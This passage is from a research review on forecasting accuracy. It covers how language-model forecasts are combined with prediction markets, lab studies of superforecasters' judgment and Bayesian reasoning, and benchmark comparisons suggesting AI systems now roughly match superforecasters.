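The argument from independent evidence is weaker here because ten runs of one model draw on much the same knowledge. Alur and colleagues instead attribute the need for extremizing to the models' caution, which they think probably comes from training on human feedback. In one example, a model was forecasting whether a 14-year-old swimming record would survive for about another month. It put the chance of the record surviving any given week above 99%, but lowered its final forecast from 98% to 97% to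 allow for unlikely events.

The system's correction is called Platt scaling, and Alur and colleagues show that it is mathematically the same as the 2014 formula. Both multiply the logarithm of the odds by a constant:

log(new odds) = *a* × log(old odds)

They set *a* to √3, about 1.73, following a theoretical paper, to avoid tuning it to their own test. This turns 70% into about 81%. They cite the 2014 paper by Baron and others, but not the journal's 2019 market experiment.

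Other researchers have combined different models instead of repeated runs of one. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026), which also cites the 2014 paper, compared the best model in each of 16 groups with pairs of weaker ones. In 11 groups, at least one weaker pair did as well as the best model or better. Each group had about 70 pairs, so this shows that a good pair usually exists, but finding one afterwards is easier than picking one in advance. Adding more models did not consistently help.

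Combining models' forecasts works better when the models make different mistakes. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026), Grok 4 ranked third among the models on its own but was the hardest to replace in the best combination, because its forecasts had a low correlation with the others. Simple averaging can make the forecast worse if one forecaster is much better than the rest. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) reports on a contest to rank business ventures before their results were known. None of several combinations beat the best single model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and adding the best human expert to that model made the ranking worse. Those combinations used simple averages and voting, without the weights based on past accuracy that helped so much in the 2019 experiment.

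### Pairing language models with markets

Alur and colleagues also essentially repeated the 2019 experiment, with a language model in place of the traders' stated probabilities. They collected 322 actively traded markets on politics, economics and technology, and made forecasts at five dates for each. The AI system scored 0.126 and the market 0.111. A weighted average, with roughly a third of the weight on the AI system, scored 0.106, about 4% better than the market alone.

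The combination was not always best. On 76 ForecastBench questions taken from prediction markets, the system scored 0.075, the market 0.097 and the combination 0.079. The system had already been given the market price for those questions, and scored 0.085 without it, so averaging the price in again could add little.

A less accurate forecaster can improve a better one if their disagreements point to the better one's mistakes. Let *g* be the market's forecast, *f* the model's, and *o* the outcome (1 or 0). Moving the forecast from *g* towards *f* by a fraction *w* gives *g* + *w*(*f* − *g*). The best choice is

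*w* = −[average of (*f* − *g*)(*g* − *o*)] / [average of (*f* − *g*)²]

If the market tends to be too high when the model is below it and too low when the model is above it, *w* is positive and the model helps. If the disagreements, however large, are unrelated to the market's errors, *w* is zero.

Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, derived this result and tested it on 4,974 questions. Their four language models could not search for news, and the best of them had a Brier score 25% worse than the existing forecasts from markets, crowds and statistical models. Yet combining the models with those forecasts improved them by 3.35%, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.8 to 4.9%. The size of the gain depended on the source:

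| Source of the existing forecast | Alone | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| Polymarket (real-money market) | 0.0601 | 0.0597 |
| Manifold (play-money market) | 0.0731 | 0.0694 |
| ForecastBench crowd questions | 0.0582 | 0.0552 |
| INFER (forecasting platform) | 0.0716 | 0.0668 |

The gain on Polymarket was too small to distinguish from zero. Across markets and crowds, the method gave the language models an average weight of 0.20 where participation was lowest and 0.03 where it was highest. This fits the 2019 finding that stated probabilities helped most in thinly traded markets. Showing the models the existing forecast before they answered roughly halved how much they could add to it, which is a good reason to collect AI forecasts independently. Tiwari and colleagues cite the Good Judgment Project's 2014 article in *Psychological Science*, but not the journal's market experiment.

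Their result still needs confirmation, because on a separate set of 1,173 later questions the improvement was similar in size but its confidence interval included zero. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) provides some support from a narrower setting. It found that combining a language model with the market price also improved forecasts in markets on whether particular words will come up in companies' earnings calls.

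Prediction markets sometimes add nothing to other forecasts. *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting* (2026) compared 16 weekly markets on US flu hospitalisations with a combined forecast from the FluSight project's disease models. The mixture of the two with the best Brier score gave the market no weight. Sixteen questions from one flu season are a small sample, but traders may have little to add when specialist models have good data.

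The language models in these tests are now well behind the best available. Better models might add more to a market, but they might add less if their forecasts are closer to the market's. Peng and colleagues describe research by Jeddi and others (2026) which found that more accurate models tended to agree more closely with human crowds.

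## Who forecasts well, and whether the skill extends to AI

Giving more weight to accurate forecasters works only if some people are reliably better than others and their records show who they are. The journal published several studies of what else sets good forecasters apart, including their intelligence, habits of thought and grasp of probability. This matters for AI because the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock co-founded, asks superforecasters to predict AI progress and uses them as the standard for judging how well language models forecast.

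### Superforecasters in the laboratory

The Good Judgment Project picked its superforecasters for their accuracy in forecasting world events. *How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) tested whether they were also good at judging similar cases alike (consistency), judging different cases differently (discrimination), and giving probabilities that obey the rules of probability, whatever the outcomes (coherence).

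The researchers ran two online surveys six months apart. Some of the forecasters answered both.

| | Superforecasters | Regular forecasters | Undergraduates |
|---|---|---|---|
| First survey | 173 | 75 | 92 |
| Second survey | 67 | 90 | 186 |

In the test of consistency and discrimination, people read sentences from an imaginary intelligence report, such as one calling it "likely" that China would take over a particular shoal in the South China Sea by the end of 2014. They gave their best number for "likely", along with the lowest and highest plausible numbers. Superforecasters left more distance between "almost impossible" and "almost certain" than the others did. They also gave narrower ranges, the study's measure of consistency. In the second survey, their range for "almost certain" averaged 20 percentage points, compared with 32 for regular forecasters and 39 for undergraduates.

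A narrow range is a doubtful sign of good judgment, because people mean different things by the same phrase. Superforecasters were no better than anyone else on the more direct measure of consistency, which was how much the event in the sentence changed people's reading of the phrase.

The first survey also had three coherence tasks. In one, people chose two of four data logs to help them work out which of two teams had sent a message. The two logs were useful only if they covered the same characteristic for both teams, so choosing at random would succeed a third of the time. Superforecasters succeeded 41% of the time, regular forecasters 36% and undergraduates 32%, but the differences were not statistically significant.

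The groups differed more clearly on the medical tasks. When asked whether to order a test that could not change the treatment, 71% of superforecasters correctly declined, compared with 63% of regular forecasters and 38% of undergraduates. When asked to choose between two tests, 77%, 63% and 54% respectively chose the more informative one. That choice made little difference, however. Based on the figures in the problem, a doctor would treat the right disease 90% of the time with the more informative test and 88% with the other.

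### The mammography problem

The second survey included five problems that require Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives. In the best-known one, 1% of 40-year-old women who attend routine screening have breast cancer. A mammogram is positive for 80% of women with cancer and for 9.6% of women without it. Respondents had to give the chance that a woman who tests positive has cancer.

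Out of 10,000 such women, 100 have cancer and 80 of them test positive. Of the 9,900 without cancer, about 950 also test positive. The chance is therefore 80 out of about 1,030, or 7.8%:

(0.01 × 0.8) / (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.096) ≈ 0.078

The tempting answer is 80%, which ignores how rare the disease is. These are the shares of each group that came within one percentage point of the right answer on each problem:

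| Problem | Superforecasters | Regular forecasters | Undergraduates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammogram | 40% | 18% | 11% |
| HIV test | 78% | 49% | 44% |
| Cookie jars | 55% | 28% | 28% |
| Cracked engine part | 46% | 19% | 6% |
| Die and urns | 34% | 13% | 5% |

All three groups did best on the HIV problem, which required little calculation. It gave the numbers of infected and uninfected people who had tested positive, 10 and 40, so the chance that someone with a positive test was infected was 10 out of 50.

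Even most superforecasters got the mammography problem wrong, and their wrong answers were about as far off as other people's. Among those who got it wrong, the average error was 44 percentage points for superforecasters, 52 for regular forecasters and 47 for undergraduates. Mellers and colleagues conclude that superforecasters were more likely to know or apply Bayes' rule, which is a narrower advantage than a better feel for probability.

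### Is good judgment one skill?

Mellers and colleagues suggest that good judgment may be more unified than psychologists had supposed. Superforecasters came first or tied for first on every task, which fits that idea. But the correlations between consistency, discrimination and coherence ranged from only 0.08 to 0.39. At the average correlation of 0.20, scores on one standard explain about 4% of the variation in scores on another.

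The evidence looks stronger when each person's results are added into a single score. That score correlated with being a superforecaster at 0.46 in the first survey and 0.60 in the second. Correcting for measurement error raised these correlations to 0.73 and 0.84 (the paper's discussion gives the second figure as 0.82).

The correction deserves caution. It divides each correlation by the square root of the score's reliability, a measure of how well the score's parts agree with one another. The published figures imply reliabilities of only about 0.40 and 0.51. The correction assumes that this disagreement is noise around a single skill, which is the point in question. Short tests are noisy, so the true correlations are probably higher than 0.20, but the study doesn't show how much higher.

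A more basic problem with comparing the groups is that superforecasters had worked in elite teams, while the regular forecasters in the study had worked alone and received no training in probability. Any advantage the superforecasters showed could therefore have come from what they learned during the tournament as well as from skills they already had. Comparing them with trained forecasters from ordinary teams would have been fairer, and testing everyone before the tournament would have been better still.

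### Open-mindedness, intelligence and track record

Actively open-minded thinking is the disposition to look for evidence against one's own view and weigh it fairly. Baron developed the idea. In *The role of actively open-minded thinking in information acquisition, accuracy, and calibration*, Haran, Ritov and Mellers (2013) tested whether it leads to better estimates. They compared it with enjoyment of hard thinking, grit (perseverance towards long-term goals) and the tendency to hold out for the best option.

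In their first experiment, 183 people saw a jumble of objects for four seconds at a time, as often as they liked, and then estimated which type was most common. Of the four traits, only open-mindedness predicted accuracy, mainly because open-minded people chose to look more often. In the second experiment, the researchers fixed the number of viewings at two, five or eight, and open-mindedness no longer predicted accuracy.

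In the third experiment, 200 people predicted the winners of ten past American football games after looking up as many facts as they wanted. The team with the better record won six of the games. On those six, open-minded people looked up more facts and predicted more winners. On the four upsets, they again looked up more facts, but this did not help, and people who had looked up more facts did worse. Forecasters cannot know in advance which games will be upsets, so the results from the six games alone overstate how useful open-mindedness was.

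The findings in the journal's 2016 training paper were nearly the opposite of those from the tournament. A combined measure of cognitive ability predicted accuracy in all four seasons. Open-mindedness did not predict it significantly in any season, and grit was associated with slightly worse forecasts in the first season. According to the paper's discussion, numeracy was not predictive, but the paper's results show that it predicted accuracy every year.

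The two papers studied different kinds of participants, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. The 2013 participants were online workers paid 50 cents, so their willingness to keep looking for information varied a great deal. The tournament's analysis covered volunteers who had each attempted more than 30 questions, and people unwilling to look things up had probably dropped out or never joined. Open-mindedness may help explain who looks for information without explaining who forecasts best among people who all do so.

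In *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021) asked how useful such traits remain once forecasters have a track record. They used data from a later IARPA tournament, with 326 volunteers in 2018 and 547 paid online workers in 2019. Before anyone had a record, personal traits and demographics explained 14% of the differences in accuracy between volunteers and 11% of those between paid workers. Intelligence helped predict accuracy in both groups. Education was the best predictor among the volunteers but had no predictive value among the paid workers, few of whom had degrees.

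Past performance became the stronger predictor once about 20 questions had closed, but among the volunteers "performance" included how many forecasts a person had made. Until about 40 questions had closed, this activity predicted later accuracy better than past accuracy did, so 20 results may not be enough to identify a good forecaster.

How past accuracy was measured also mattered. A simple average penalises people who choose hard questions or forecast early. Himmelstein and colleagues tried a model that adjusts for timing and estimates how difficult each question is and how well the question separates strong from weak forecasters. With 80 closed questions in the first season, predictions using this model explained 57% of the differences in later accuracy, compared with 34% using a simple average.

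Using these estimates to weight a crowd's forecasts brought a much smaller practical gain. In the first season, weighting by traits alone improved the crowd's Brier score from 0.271 to 0.239, and the best method that added track records reached 0.236. In the second season, traits improved the score from 0.339 to 0.331, and track records brought it to about 0.324. An organisation with no track records yet could therefore get a useful part of the benefit from a short test.

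### Superforecasters' record on AI

The Forecasting Research Institute's panels rely on both track records and expertise. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people between June and October 2022, including superforecasters and specialists in AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. The Institute also runs a recurring survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the survey's February 2026 results included superforecasters' views on when AI would beat them at forecasting.

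By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall.

The superforecasters did badly on AI. According to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, a secondary source, they gave an average probability of 9.7% to the AI advances that happened, compared with 24.6% from the specialists. Both groups' estimates were much too low. These averages cover only advances that happened, so anyone who gave high probabilities to everything would look good on them, and they are consistent with the two groups being equally accurate across all 38 questions.

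Most later forecasts of AI progress were also too low. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared predictions with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic.

One plausible reason is that superforecasters start from base rates, which will be too low if progress speeds up. The football experiment showed the same problem on a small scale, since more research made predictions worse when the past was a bad guide. Himmelstein and colleagues had also warned that their results might not apply outside geopolitics. A good geopolitical record is still a reason to invite someone onto an AI panel, but not to prefer their forecast to a specialist's.

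The Institute's method of choosing forecasters fits the journal's findings on track records, but its clearest link to the journal is Tetlock, who co-wrote both the 2017 laboratory study and the original paper on ForecastBench, which the Institute runs.

### Language models against superforecasters

The best AI systems are now about as accurate as superforecasters on ForecastBench, which has 500 yes/no questions in each round. Half are "market questions" from forecasting platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus. The other half are "dataset questions", which software generates from data on subjects such as share prices and armed conflict.

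The gap between the best language models and superforecasters has narrowed. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* gave the best model a Brier score of 0.101 and superforecasters 0.081, on the scale from 0 to 1. The institute's later update, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, put the gap at 0.017 and projected that it would close in November 2026.

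The gap seems to have closed sooner. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system, which ranked highest, and between 0.14 and 0.16 for the others. The lower values are weaker support for equality, since a modest human lead could easily produce them.

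People and machines did not answer the same questions. Thirty-nine superforecasters made their forecasts once, in July 2024, and the AI systems answered later ones. To compare them on market questions, the benchmark subtracts the market price's Brier score on each question from the forecaster's. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, worked through this calculation with data from August 2026:

- On the 57 market questions with known outcomes, superforecasters scored 0.0830 and the market 0.1003, a difference of −0.0173.
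- Adding the market's average score across the whole question pool, 0.0769, gives 0.0596.
- The published index is 100 × (1 − √0.0596), or about 75.6, where 100 is perfect and constant forecasts of 50% would score about 50.

Cassi scored 76.6. Its lead is small, and scores on the index change with the question pool. Superforecasters had scored 80.3 in April, then lost nearly five points because the pool became harder, even though they had not changed any forecasts.

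Both sides could also see a market price before answering. A forecaster who submitted that price would have scored about 70.9, and most AI systems did worse. The Institute's test models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Dominus found that only Cassi and the superforecasters showed much sign of improving on the price, and that neither result remained statistically significant after correcting for the testing of 527 entries.

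Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim of parity. Its *Not So Fast* objects that improving AI systems are being compared with a human result from 2024. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* adds that the superforecasters answered many questions under severe time pressure, without teams or the chance to update their forecasts. The company has an obvious interest in the outcome, but this objection is a good one because teams and frequent updating were a large part of how the Good Judgment Project's elite forecasters worked. The benchmark therefore probably understates what they could do. The Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

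Metaculus runs a more direct contest in which ten professional forecasters and AI systems answer the same questions. Wilson (2026) reported on 1 December, in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, that the professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a difference far too small to be statistically significant. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20.03 points. In the individual rankings, professionals still took the top four places, but they held six of the top ten, down from nine the season before.

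Two different comparisons therefore point to near equality on ordinary forecasting questions. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, goes slightly further and says that AI now equals or beats the best humans on them. It is still unclear how well AI does on other kinds of question, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

### Coherence tests for language models

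Forecasting benchmarks can't be scored until the events happen. A coherence test can be scored at once, so it would be a useful substitute if coherent models were also accurate. There is some evidence for this link in people. Mellers and colleagues cite earlier studies in which giving more weight to coherent forecasters made a crowd's forecast over 30% more accurate than a simple average.

Correcting incoherent probabilities always improves the score a little. Suppose a model gives an event a 70% chance of happening and, when asked separately, a 50% chance of not happening. The two should add up to 100%, so the correction subtracts 10 points from each, giving 60% and 40%. On the journal's scale, where lower is better, the Brier score falls from 0.34 to 0.32 if the event happens and from 0.74 to 0.72 if it doesn't.

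But coherence alone doesn't make a forecaster accurate. A model that always answered 50% to both questions would pass this test perfectly, even if it had no information about the events. The 2017 study tested only people, and even among them the link between coherence and accuracy could partly reflect training, so it can't establish that a coherent language model will forecast well.

The laboratory problems would also need replacing. The mammography problem, for example, has appeared in textbooks and papers for decades, so a language model may reproduce the answer from its training data. A better test would give many models new sets of logically related questions about future events, score their answers for coherence immediately, and later check whether the most coherent models were the most accurate.
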